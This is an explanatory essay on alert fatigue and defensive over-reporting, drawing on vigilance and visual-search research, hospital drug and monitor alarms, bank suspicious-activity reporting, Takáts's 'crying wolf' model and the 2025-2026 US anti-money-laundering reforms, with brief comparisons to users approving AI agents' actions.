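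In the first two experiments to apply signal detection theory to the problem, both published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became stricter about what they reported as a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, fell. In the late 1970s, Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell across a much wider range of tasks.

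Some of those declines may come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity (d′). In many vigilance experiments, people raise almost no false alarms, so when they become stricter about what they flag, their catch rate drops but their false-alarm rate can hardly fall. The calculated d′ then drops even if they can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a list of words. For some participants, the list also contained other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to the other animals, they found that people had become stricter about what they counted as a target but no less able to tell the two apart. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier literature.

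A third explanation is that people stop looking. A watcher who daydreams for a minute misses every signal and raises no false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. One large dataset had shown evidence for a loss of sensitivity, but when researchers reanalysed it with a method that allows for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead. Klein and Feltmate think losses of sensitivity should not be dismissed altogether. However, a stricter criterion is the more consistent finding, and lapses deserve more attention than they have usually received.

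These results apply only loosely to a bank's alert queue, because an alert stays on the screen until the analyst closes it, whereas Mackworth's double step lasted only a moment. Watching an AI agent's actions scroll past is more like the radar operator's task.

Much of the evidence also comes from laboratory tasks, although about half of the 30 or so newer studies that Swets reviewed in 1977 were industrial. Among working professionals, a video study of 38 nurses found that they answered bedside alarms a little more slowly with each hour of their shift, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

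### Looking for something rare

People also miss rare targets when the image stays in front of them. Wolfe and colleagues had people search for targets that appeared in either half of the images or only 1% of them. People missed 7% of the targets when they were common and 30% when they were rare, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Airport screeners and radiologists do similar work. Screening mammography in North America, for example, finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

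The best summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combines 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of searches with rare targets and searches in which about half the images contained one. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one. The average standardized effect was 1.80, which is very large for psychology. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change significantly. In most of the rare-target conditions, 2 to 5% of images contained a target, which is similar to the invented bank, where 3.8% of alerts are true.

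The true effect is probably smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when unremarkable results go unpublished. The researchers also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

The rare-target effect occurs in trained professionals as well as inexperienced volunteers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments that found it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

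Feedback may matter more than expertise. The shift was larger when searchers learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and people come to expect nothing. When Lyu and colleagues had experts and novices look for abnormal blood cells, both groups became stricter about calling a cell abnormal if they received such feedback, but neither changed significantly without it. In some classification tasks without feedback, people become more lenient and start to count milder examples as members of the rare category.

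Bank analysts rarely learn whether a closed alert involved a criminal, so experiments with constant feedback may overstate how much their attention changes. But analysts still learn that most alerts are false, because senior reviewers return their weak cases and people throughout the industry repeat that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives. A user approving an AI agent's actions is closer to the experiments with feedback, because they see the results of many actions right away and nearly all are harmless.

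Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the missed targets to wandering attention rather than a stricter criterion. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they measured how often 60 members of the public lost focus while searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of images. Some of the effect may also be specific to laboratory tasks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who repeatedly press the "nothing here" key can start to press it too early. An analyst who has to write a reason for closing an alert is less likely to make that mistake, unless the reason is a stock phrase.

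The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was interrupting the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. Searchers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect if they had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from other items.

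### Answering alarms as often as they are true

People who respond to alarms often adjust to how reliable the alarms have been. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described *probability matching*, in which the share of alarms people respond to is close to the share that are true.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when all alarms look alike. If a quarter of them are true, a person who answers a random quarter makes the right choice 62.5% of the time and catches only a quarter of the real emergencies. Ignoring every alarm would be right 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would catch all the real emergencies.

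A reviewer who can tell true alerts from false ones misses fewer of the true ones. Suppose the bank's analysts learned that about 4,000 alerts were true and therefore escalated about that many. With d′ still at 2.17, they would catch 53% of the true alerts, compared with 70% when they escalated 7,800. Some of the alerts they escalated would be harmless, so they would miss many true ones.

Matching may also explain part of the decline in detection during long watches. Craig analysed 30 published vigilance studies and found that people tended to report too many signals at first, then reduced their reports towards the true number as they learned how rare signals were. As they did so, they caught a smaller share of the real signals. If matching does contribute to the decline, a new reviewer's first weeks are a misleading guide to later performance.

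The evidence for matching comes mainly from laboratory tasks with simple alarms. Hospital studies are consistent with matching but can't establish it, because a nurse knows much more about a patient than whether the last alarm was false.

### Accepting the machine's verdict

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Complacency* is the related tendency to stop checking an automated system because it usually works. In their 2010 review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

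Automation bias would lead a bank analyst to escalate too many alerts, since each alert marks an item as suspicious. Experience with false alerts has the opposite effect, and closure rates at large banks suggest that this effect is usually stronger. Automation bias can still affect how analysts treat unflagged items, because an analyst who takes the absence of an alert to mean that an item is legitimate has no reason to examine it.

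An approval prompt asks a person to allow or refuse one action by an AI agent. Accepting the machine's judgment means allowing the action, because the agent proposed it. Experience also favours allowing it, because most earlier actions were harmless. In the same way, both influences favour dismissing an alert that a bank's software has marked as probably harmless.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the older research to AI agents. They describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention. They also cite work showing that experienced software developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

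This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' self-reports. These reports make the problem plausible, but they don't show how many harmful actions people approve because of it.

### What hospitals have recorded

In hospitals, a doctor or pharmacist can go back to a patient's chart and judge whether someone was right to dismiss an alert, which banks mostly have no way to do. Prescribing software warns about problems such as allergies, dangerous drug combinations and doses too high for a patient with weak kidneys. A prescriber *overrides* a warning by going ahead with the order.

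*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Prescribers overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Common reasons for an override were that the prescriber would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

The type of alert accounts for part of this range. Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatients included the following types.

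| Alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% |

Prescribers overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, although most of the allergy overrides were justified and most of the kidney overrides were not. Multiplying each override rate by the share of overrides that were wrong gives the share of all alerts that prescribers wrongly overrode, which was about 6% for allergy alerts and 69% for kidney alerts. A hospital that monitored only override rates would not have noticed this difference.

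These judgments are less certain than the percentages make them look. In another study, Nanji and colleagues judged 62% of overridden interaction alerts appropriate, and across the studies in the review that share ranged from 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, but each research team set its own rules for what counted as appropriate.

Bedside monitors produce far more alarms than prescribing software does. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 461 adults in intensive care at one medical centre over 31 days. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Specially trained nurses checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found 88.8% of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous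 rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

### Too much work or too many useless alerts

Alert fatigue can arise because clinicians have too much to do, because too many alerts are uninformative, or because a familiar alert loses its effect. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tries to separate these explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

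Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. On that estimate, a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% after one more per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points.

The numbers of patients and visits made no difference, but these were annual totals. They don't measure how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared, so time pressure could still have had an effect.

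Ancker and colleagues also found little sign that clinicians got used to an alert. Of the six newly introduced reminders they followed, only one showed an early peak followed by a decline. That was a flu vaccination reminder, which probably became less useful as more patients got vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to settle the question, and an earlier study by Embi and Leonard found that responses to alerts inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

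Clinicians seem to have made many of their decisions only once. They overrode 99.9% of repeat drug alerts if they had overridden the first alert of that kind for the patient, and 58.4% if they had accepted it. Reusing a decision is sensible if the patient's condition and medicines haven't changed, but a clinician who does so automatically will not notice when they have. Removing repeats would reduce the number of alerts without requiring clinicians to be more attentive. Ancker and colleagues did not assess which overrides were mistakes, however, so they could not show that removing repeats would prevent harmful ones.

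In research on bedside alarms, it has also been difficult to separate the effect of false alarms from that of workload. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. On the general ward, 1% of alarms about a patient's condition required action. Nurses there took an estimated 7.7 minutes to respond to a potentially critical alarm when the patient's monitor had produced fewer than 30 alarms that required no action in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes when it had produced 80 or more. In intensive care, the times were 2.8 and 8.5 minutes.

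The study was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse whose patient has set off 80 alarms may have learned to distrust the monitor, or may have spent two hours running between beds.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

If 99 alarms in 100 need no action, a nurse who ran to every one would neglect other patients. Doctors can justify overriding drug alerts in the same way. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reviewed 382 drug alerts and found only 7.3% of them clinically relevant, although the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. In hospital interviews from 2026, reported in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said of the poor alerts at their hospital, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue".

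The best evidence for this view comes from the Philadelphia nurses. In the hospital's later study, which used 551 hours of video, they took seven minutes on average to answer an alarm, but less than one minute when the alarm called for action. Christopher Bonafide, who led the study, saw this as a sign that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. The type of alarm probably helped them, since they responded fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms.

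Nurses can safely ignore most alarms if they have other information about the patient. A bank analyst often has only the file, and a user of an AI agent may see only a line of code and a button. When reviewers know little beyond the alert itself, those who dismiss alerts out of habit cannot pick out the few that matter.

Even good background knowledge sometimes fails. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died after several low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025), an intensive care nurse said that when the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days, "I would just press the button to silence it". Another described a patient whose blood pressure dropped while a colleague's back was turned and the alarm was already silenced. Prescribers in Nanji's study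 also overrode most of the kidney alerts that reviewers thought deserved a response.

In signal detection theory, a reviewer should escalate an alert when the odds that it is true are greater than the harm of a needless escalation divided by the harm of a miss. In the invented bank, the original analysts escalate anything with at least a 12% chance of being true, as if a miss were about seven times as bad as a needless escalation. The stricter analysts wait for a 37% chance, as if a miss were less than twice as bad. Both groups are equally able to tell true alerts from false ones, and both could be acting rationally if they disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is.

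False alarms and missed problems often don't affect the person reviewing an alert in the same proportion as they affect everyone else. A doctor loses time to every interruption, but the patient suffers most of the harm when the doctor wrongly overrides an alert. If missing a criminal cost a bank 100 times as much as a needless escalation, analysts should escalate any alert with about a 1% chance of being true. The average alert has a 3.8% chance, so an analyst facing those costs could justify escalating alerts without reading them.

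## Why institutions report too much

US law makes missing a criminal far more costly to a bank than filing a needless SAR. FinCEN can fine a bank for failing to report suspicious activity, but nobody fines it for reporting an innocent customer. The bank's main expense for a needless report is staff time. At $50 an hour, that is about $100 using FinCEN's estimate of 1.98 hours per SAR, or about $1,070 using the 21 hours that large banks reported. Investigators then have to read or search past the report, and the customer's name goes into a government database.

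*Defensive filing* means reporting an item mainly to avoid blame, not because anyone at the bank finds it suspicious. In the invented example, analysts escalate 7,800 cases, of which 2,800 are true. If the senior reviewers report 90% of the true cases and 10% of the harmless ones, the bank files about 3,020 SARs, and 83% of them concern real crime. After FinCEN fines a competitor, the bank starts filing on every escalated case. It now files 7,800 SARs, and 36% of them concern real crime.

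The 4,780 extra reports include 280 true ones, or one in 17. Defensive filing catches some criminals, and a government might welcome it if it thought catching each one was worth more than 16 wasted reports. But the bank has no reason to make that comparison, because other people read the reports. Filing on every case also misses the 2,200 criminal account-months that never reached the senior reviewers.

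### Warnings after the Patriot Act

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 strengthened the anti-money-laundering rules after the September 11 attacks. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2006) reports that annual filings by banks and other depository institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 44,500 a year from 2001 to 2004. Filings by all institutions grew faster, largely because casinos, money services businesses and others had also come under the reporting rules.

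In October 2004 FinCEN's director, William Fox, told a conference of bank lawyers and compliance officers that institutions were filing defensively. According to BankersOnline's *FinCEN Director Bewails "Defensive Filing"*, he had seen them file more and more reports that did not meet the legal standard, often on the advice of their lawyers or risk managers. Fox thought the institutions were "somewhat justifiably" afraid of looking soft on money laundering or terrorist financing. FinCEN had fined Riggs Bank $25 million that May, and AmSouth Bank's penalties totaled $50 million that October.

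Fox had also heard "too many stories" of examiners judging a bank by how many SARs similar-sized institutions filed. An examiner can count reports quickly, but has to read the case to decide whether a report was justified. If a low count leads to awkward questions and a high one doesn't, each bank has a reason to stay above the average, and the average can rise without any change in crime.

Fox warned that needless reports make the rest less useful and put information about innocent people into government computers. One well-known report of suspected money laundering wrongly named Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate. In April 2005 FinCEN again warned that banks were coming to believe they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

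The rise in filings is weaker evidence of over-reporting than these warnings are, because better detection could also have caused it. U.S. Bank, for example, installed its monitoring software in 2004. To distinguish the two causes, someone would have to read a sample of reports and judge how many met the standard.

### How a higher fine can make reports useless

Takáts built a mathematical model of the problem, in which a bank handles a single transaction that may be money laundering. It unfolds in five steps:

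1. The transaction is either legal or laundering, and the bank cannot be sure which.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring. If it does, it receives a signal, which is either high (suspicious) or low.
3. The bank decides whether to report. A bank that has not monitored cannot report.
4. The government sees only whether there is a report. It then chooses how hard to investigate, which determines its chance of discovering the truth.
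5. If the government finds laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

The government would like the bank to monitor transactions and report only those with high signals. The government could then investigate the reported transactions thoroughly and the others lightly. The size of the fine determines whether the bank will cooperate.

In an invented example, suppose 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 18% of transactions, half of which are laundering. Of the transactions with a low signal, 1.2% are laundering. Monitoring costs $10 per transaction and a report costs $100. In the model, the government's best chance of discovering laundering is proportional to the probability of laundering given what the government has seen. The example sets the two equal, so the government has a 50% chance of uncovering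 laundering when the bank reports a high signal.

| Fine | What the bank does | Share of transactions reported | Share of laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $3,100 | Doesn't monitor | 0% | 10% |
| $25,500 to $672,000 | Monitors and reports high signals | 18% | 45% |
| Above $672,000 | Monitors and reports everything | 100% | 10% |

When the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not monitoring. The government then receives no reports, so it investigates every transaction, each with a 10% chance of success.

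Monitoring begins to pay at a fine of $25,500 if the government investigates unreported transactions lightly. A bank that doesn't monitor can expect about $31 in fines per transaction. A bank that monitors pays $10 for monitoring, an average of $18 for reports and about $3 in expected fines, which also adds up to about $31. For fines between $3,100 and $25,500, the model has no stable outcome in which the bank and the government each stick to one course of action.

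The upper limit comes from the low signals. If the bank doesn't report such a transaction, there is a 1.2% chance that it is laundering and a 1.2% chance that the government would find out, so the chance of a fine is about 1 in 6,700. With a $672,000 fine, the expected loss is $100, the price of a report. Above that, the bank saves money by reporting transactions it believes are probably innocent. In general, the highest fine that keeps reports informative is

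c / (q × s),

where c is the cost of a report, q is the chance that a transaction with a low signal is laundering, and s is the chance that the government would discover it.

When the bank reports everything, the government learns no more than when the bank reports nothing, and the share of laundering it prosecutes falls back to 10%. The government's average chance of discovering the truth about a transaction is the same in all three rows, but only in the middle row can it concentrate on the right transactions. The last row is worse than the first because the bank now spends $110 per transaction on monitoring and reporting that help no one. Reports lose their value suddenly because the signal has only two values, and the loss would be more gradual with a finer scale of suspicion.

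Takáts's first remedy is to lower fines that have gone above the limit. Supervisors could also give banks with good reporting records a period free of fines. Another remedy is a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double the cost of a report and raise the upper limit to about $1.34 million, but the lower one to only $42,000. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, because each additional report would still be more expensive for the bank that files it.

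A fee can also help when no fine would work alone. If monitoring cost more than $720 per transaction in the example, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. A fee that made each report more expensive would allow a fine to make the bank monitor without making it report everything.

The model also implies that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful. The government would then investigate more, so an unreported crime would be more likely to be discovered, and the same fine would give the bank a stronger incentive to report. If laundering did 50% more harm, the upper limit in the example would drop by a third, to $448,000. Takáts therefore suggests that the Patriot Act's higher fines may have been a mistake.

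### How well the model fits

In Takáts's model, a report is only a yes or no. A real SAR includes a narrative, which can show whether the bank has strong evidence or only a vague concern. Readers can use it to sort strong reports from weak ones, provided that banks describe their doubts candidly and someone has time to read the narratives. The government in the model also uses reports to choose whom to investigate. Needless reports on other people do much less harm to an investigator who already has a suspect's name and searches the database for it.

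Takáts also assumes that the government fines a bank for each crime it fails to report. In practice, regulators mostly penalize banks for inadequate monitoring and reporting programs. Takáts acknowledges this but argues that regulators judge a program by whether it catches activity that later proves suspicious. U.S. Bank's case fits both descriptions, since FinCEN objected to the caps, and the look-backs counted the reports the bank should have filed.

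Takáts tests the model by comparing trends in fines, filings and prosecutions. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and filings rose too. Federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although the estimated amount of laundering was roughly stable.

The timing is a problem for this argument because prosecutions began to fall two years before the Patriot Act and three years before FinCEN's series of fines begins. Takáts cites a sixfold rise in fines and restitution between 1996 and 2001, but that total includes penalties on individuals, so it doesn't show how much pressure banks were under. The prosecution figures also count only cases in which laundering was the most serious offence, so they might leave out a drug dealer's conviction that a SAR helped secure.

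The trends are compatible with the model but give it little support, because there are fewer than ten annual figures and no comparison group, and prosecutors could have changed their priorities for many other reasons. The data also don't show whether fines have passed the point where they do more harm than good. The model's logic still explains why a bank might sensibly report a customer it believes is innocent.

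Takáts saw signs in 2005 that the pressure was easing. The Justice Department had centralized decisions to prosecute banks under the Bank Secrecy Act, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had indicated that it did not have a zero-tolerance policy. If the pressure did ease, the later penalties against U.S. Bank and TD Bank show that the change did not last.

### Banks that profit from looking away

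Takáts treats banks as honest informants that gain nothing from criminal customers. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues drop that assumption. In their model, a bank chooses how strictly to report. A strict policy lowers its risk of a fine but drives away risky customers, some of whom are criminals. A bank that earns little from its ordinary business has more reason to want those customers, so it chooses a laxer policy.

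Such a bank could file more reports or fewer, because it reports a smaller share of the suspicious transactions it handles but also attracts more of them. If the bank reported 80% of 100 suspicious transactions before and 60% of 200 afterwards, its reports would rise from 80 to 120, and the number of suspicious transactions it failed to report would rise from 20 to 80.

Gao and colleagues compared SAR filings per person across US counties. Counties had more filings when their banks faced more competition, earned lower profits or had less capital. A one-standard-deviation increase in the concentration of the local banking market, which means less competition, was associated with 11% to 16% fewer SARs.

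Low profits and high crime might occur in the same places. To separate their effects, the researchers used the shale gas boom, which brought unexpected deposits to banks with branches in the drilling areas. Other counties where those banks had branches then produced fewer SARs. The result held when the researchers controlled for filings by casinos and money services businesses, a rough measure of local crime.

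This is good evidence that banks' finances affect how much they report. The evidence that struggling banks are laxer is less direct, because nobody can observe the suspicious activity a bank fails to report. Gao and colleagues estimate it with a statistical model, so the result depends on the model's assumptions. A struggling bank might instead file more reports because it could not afford a fine.

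The researchers considered that explanation, which they call "hedging". They reasoned that defensive reports should be unrelated to real misconduct, but found that banks with more SARs were more likely to commit violations later. This counts against the idea that the extra reports were all noise. But it doesn't rule out defensive filing, because a bank that knows its controls are weak may expect trouble and file more reports to protect itself.

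A bank can also report too much and too little at once. If an analyst closes an alert and the customer later turns out to be a criminal, the file shows that the bank had a warning and ignored it. Filing a SAR protects the bank from being accused of this. If the bank never writes the rule that would have produced the alert, there is no such file. TD Bank avoided alerts in this way, and U.S. Bank capped them. A bank that limits alerts in either way can still file a SAR on every doubtful case that reaches its senior reviewers.

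Lower fines might discourage needless reports, but they would also make it cheaper for banks not to monitor. To correct both mistakes, a regulator would have to put less pressure on banks to report doubtful cases while checking more closely what they leave unmonitored.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

US regulators have started to reduce the pressure to report. In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators jointly answered four questions about SARs. In the announcement, Treasury official John Hurley said that reports should give law enforcement useful information rather than "overwhelming the system with noise" (FinCEN, 2025).

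The joint answers include the advice on deposits near $10,000 and the statement that banks need no separate review for continuing activity. In October 2000 FinCEN had suggested "a general rule of thumb" for how often to report continuing activity, and over time people came to treat the review that grew out of it as a requirement. Doing an unnecessary review took some staff time, but skipping it risked criticism from an examiner.

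Banks also do not have to document a decision not to file, and if they choose to, a short statement is usually enough. FinCEN estimated that this documentation took 25 minutes, which cost about $21 per case. Removing it makes reporting more expensive relative to not reporting, which works like a small fee on reports in Takáts's model. But without a written reason, an auditor has more difficulty finding out later whether anyone considered the case.

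The answers apply now, but they do not change the law or set new expectations for supervisors. They offer little more than reassurance to a bank that already understood its obligations.

The larger change is still a proposal. On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed new rules that would separate the design of an AML program from its operation (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). FinCEN generally would not take enforcement action against a bank with a properly designed program unless the bank had a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. Examiners and auditors could not substitute their subjective judgment for a bank's reasonable, risk-based decisions. Banking supervisors would normally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant action.

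When deciding whether to act, FinCEN's director would consider whether a bank had provided "highly useful information" to law enforcement or national security officials. That would give banks some credit for good reports, though it would not charge them for useless ones. The threshold would also reduce the threat of punishment for isolated failures, which is close to Takáts's first remedy. But it applies to the rules on AML programs, and separate regulations require banks to file SARs, so it may not do much to reassure a bank that fears missing a single report.

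Three other regulators issued a matching proposal in April. The Federal Reserve followed on July 7 with one that uses the same threshold but omits the requirement to consult FinCEN, as WilmerHale's *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies* (2026) explains. The comment periods closed in June and September. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) still described all of these rules as proposals in late October, and none was final by early December. If FinCEN adopts its rule unchanged, the rule will take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues it, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity (2026).

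Large penalties have continued in the meantime. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

### The fear of weaker supervision

Critics of the proposal mostly share its aims. In *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S. (2026) supports a focus on useful reports but warns that a bank can also cut its alerts by dismissing staff, making its monitoring less sensitive or ignoring risky customers. It wants the rule to state that a drop in alerts or reports does not by itself show that a program works. It also wants "significant or systemic" to cover repeated small failures and serious failures in a single line of business.

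In its 2026 comment of the same title, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, similarly objects that a sanctioned company or drug cartel needs only one gap at one bank, so serious laundering can occur without a systemic failure. FDD cites a network that allegedly used fake companies to move $92 million through North Carolina branches of three large banks. It proposes that before each examination, examiners see data on how law enforcement has used the bank's SARs, along with signs of defensive filing. This would give them a better basis for comparison than filing counts.

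In *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) explains that he voted against the Fed's version of the proposal because it does not define the new threshold. The threshold would also apply to "matters requiring attention", the notices that supervisors use to tell a bank to fix a problem. Supervisors might therefore have to wait longer before sending these notices as well as before imposing fines.

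U.S. Bank's history makes this worry credible. Its staff justified the caps on alerts as a way to focus on the more productive rules, and a bank could defend the same decision today as "risk-based". An examiner who saw only the written policy might find it hard to object. But the proposal, in a passage quoted by FDD, would let examiners ask whether a bank knew, or should have known, that a lack of resources could cause its program to fail. Examiners could have answered that question from U.S. Bank's below-threshold tests and internal memos. Much would depend on whether examiners asked for such records, and on whether banks kept running tests that could produce evidence against them.

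### How blame sets the direction of error

Some reviewers face more pressure to work quickly than to avoid misses, and they tend to let everything through. The Wachovia unit that referred none of its alerts was under pressure to eliminate a backlog. A doctor who stops to consider a drug alert keeps a patient waiting, and a user who studies an AI agent's approval prompt holds up their own work. The delay is certain and immediate, while the harm from a missed problem is unlikely and may fall on someone else.

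The table shows the effect of both kinds of pressure on the invented bank's 103,950 alerts, of which 3.8% are true. Pressure is assumed to change only how much evidence the analysts require, not how well they tell true alerts from harmless ones (d′ = 2.17). Analysts who fear misses escalate 99.9% of the true alerts, while those who fear delay escalate 5%.

| Analysts | Alerts escalated | Share of escalated alerts that are true | Alerts closed | Share of closed alerts that are true |
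|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 7,800 | 36% | 96,150 | 1.2% |
| Blamed for misses | 86,100 | 4.6% | 17,800 | 0.02% |
| Blamed for delay | 207 | 97% | 103,700 | 3.7% |

When analysts fear misses, they escalate most alerts, so an escalated alert is hardly more likely to be true than an unread one. If they fear delay instead, they close most alerts, and a closed alert is almost as likely to be true as it was before review. The next reader therefore learns almost nothing from the usual decision, even though the analysts are as skilled as before.

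When analysts give the same answer to almost every alert, their rare exceptions are still very informative. If an analyst who escalates nearly everything closes an alert, it is almost certainly harmless, and if one who closes nearly everything escalates an alert, somebody should read it at once. This holds only while the analysts keep examining the alerts. They have little reason to study each file when their answer rarely changes, and once they stop, even the exceptions become arbitrary and the review exists in name only.

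A manager who wants to penalize misses and needless escalations in proportion to their harm has to find out which decisions were wrong. Takáts's reporting fee partly avoids this problem because the bank pays it on every report, useful or not.

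## What the reports are worth to those who receive them

Banks seldom find out what investigators do with their reports, so they usually can't tell which ones were worth filing. The public figures seem to conflict, but they measure different things and could all be right. Large banks say that law enforcement follows up on about one SAR in 25. The government counts tens of millions of database searches a year, and at one agency nearly nine in ten new cases have a filing on the main suspect.

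### What banks hear back

The one-in-25 figure comes from the Bank Policy Institute's study of 2017 data, which also produced the counts of 16 million alerts and 640,000 SARs. Its 19 participants, with assets from about $50 billion to more than $500 billion, supplied the figures from their own records. Among the banks that tracked law enforcement inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs led to an inquiry. For currency transaction reports (CTRs), the routine reports of cash transactions above $10,000, the average was 0.44%.

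The institute has an interest in low figures because it lobbies for higher reporting thresholds and simpler forms. Its general counsel, John Court, told a House subcommittee that most SARs and CTRs are of limited value to law enforcement (*Testimony of John Court*, 2026).

The 4% figure also has weaknesses unrelated to motive. A median gives a bank with few SARs the same weight as one with many, so multiplying it by 640,000 would not give the number of SARs that investigators pursued. Investigators contact a bank only when they want something more from it, so the figure misses cases where an agent reads a SAR and finds the needed account number or rules out a suspect. But it also counts some inquiries that would have come without a SAR, because the investigators already suspected the customer.

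### How many reports anyone opens

Government access logs avoid some of these problems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, obtained the logs for CTRs. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) covers more than 167 million CTRs that institutions filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. By the end of that period, law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of these CTRs at least once and fewer than 1% of them more than twice.

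Some agencies also copy the data into their own systems. GAO counted access through both those systems and the portal, and found that agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years' reports in fiscal 2023.

Agencies had less time to access recent reports, but extra time makes only a modest difference. They accessed 5.7% of CTRs within three years of filing, and 7.6% of those filed in 2014 within nine years.

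Access logs are an imprecise measure of how many reports people read. The portal lets a user download up to 5,000 reports at once, and the system at the tax agency's criminal branch logs an access whenever someone loads a page that includes a CTR among other material. Users can also read part of each report in the portal's search results without leaving a log entry.

These logs suggest that banks see only a small part of investigators' use of their reports. The banks in the institute's study heard back on 0.44% of their CTRs, while agencies accessed 5.7% of CTRs within three years, about 13 times the share. The two figures cover different banks and years, and some of the accesses were bulk downloads, so the ratio is rough and can't be used to estimate how many SARs agencies open. But the share of SARs that somebody reads is probably well above the 4% that banks heard back on.

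GAO published no such percentage for SARs. The nearest figure is for SARs about structuring, which agencies accessed more than 450,000 times a year through the portal from 2019 to 2022. Institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year. The ratio of these numbers isn't the share of SARs that agencies read, because an agent can open the same SAR more than once or open one from an earlier year.

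### What the government counts

FinCEN measures the use of reports mainly by tracking investigators' activity. It counts 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025 but does not say how many returned a report or how many of those reports anyone read. IRS Criminal Investigation (IRS-CI), the tax agency's criminal branch, ran more than 3.9 million of them, according to its *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25*. That is about 1,400 for every investigation it opened that year. Some of these searches were for older cases, but software or agents screening large numbers of people probably ran many of the rest.

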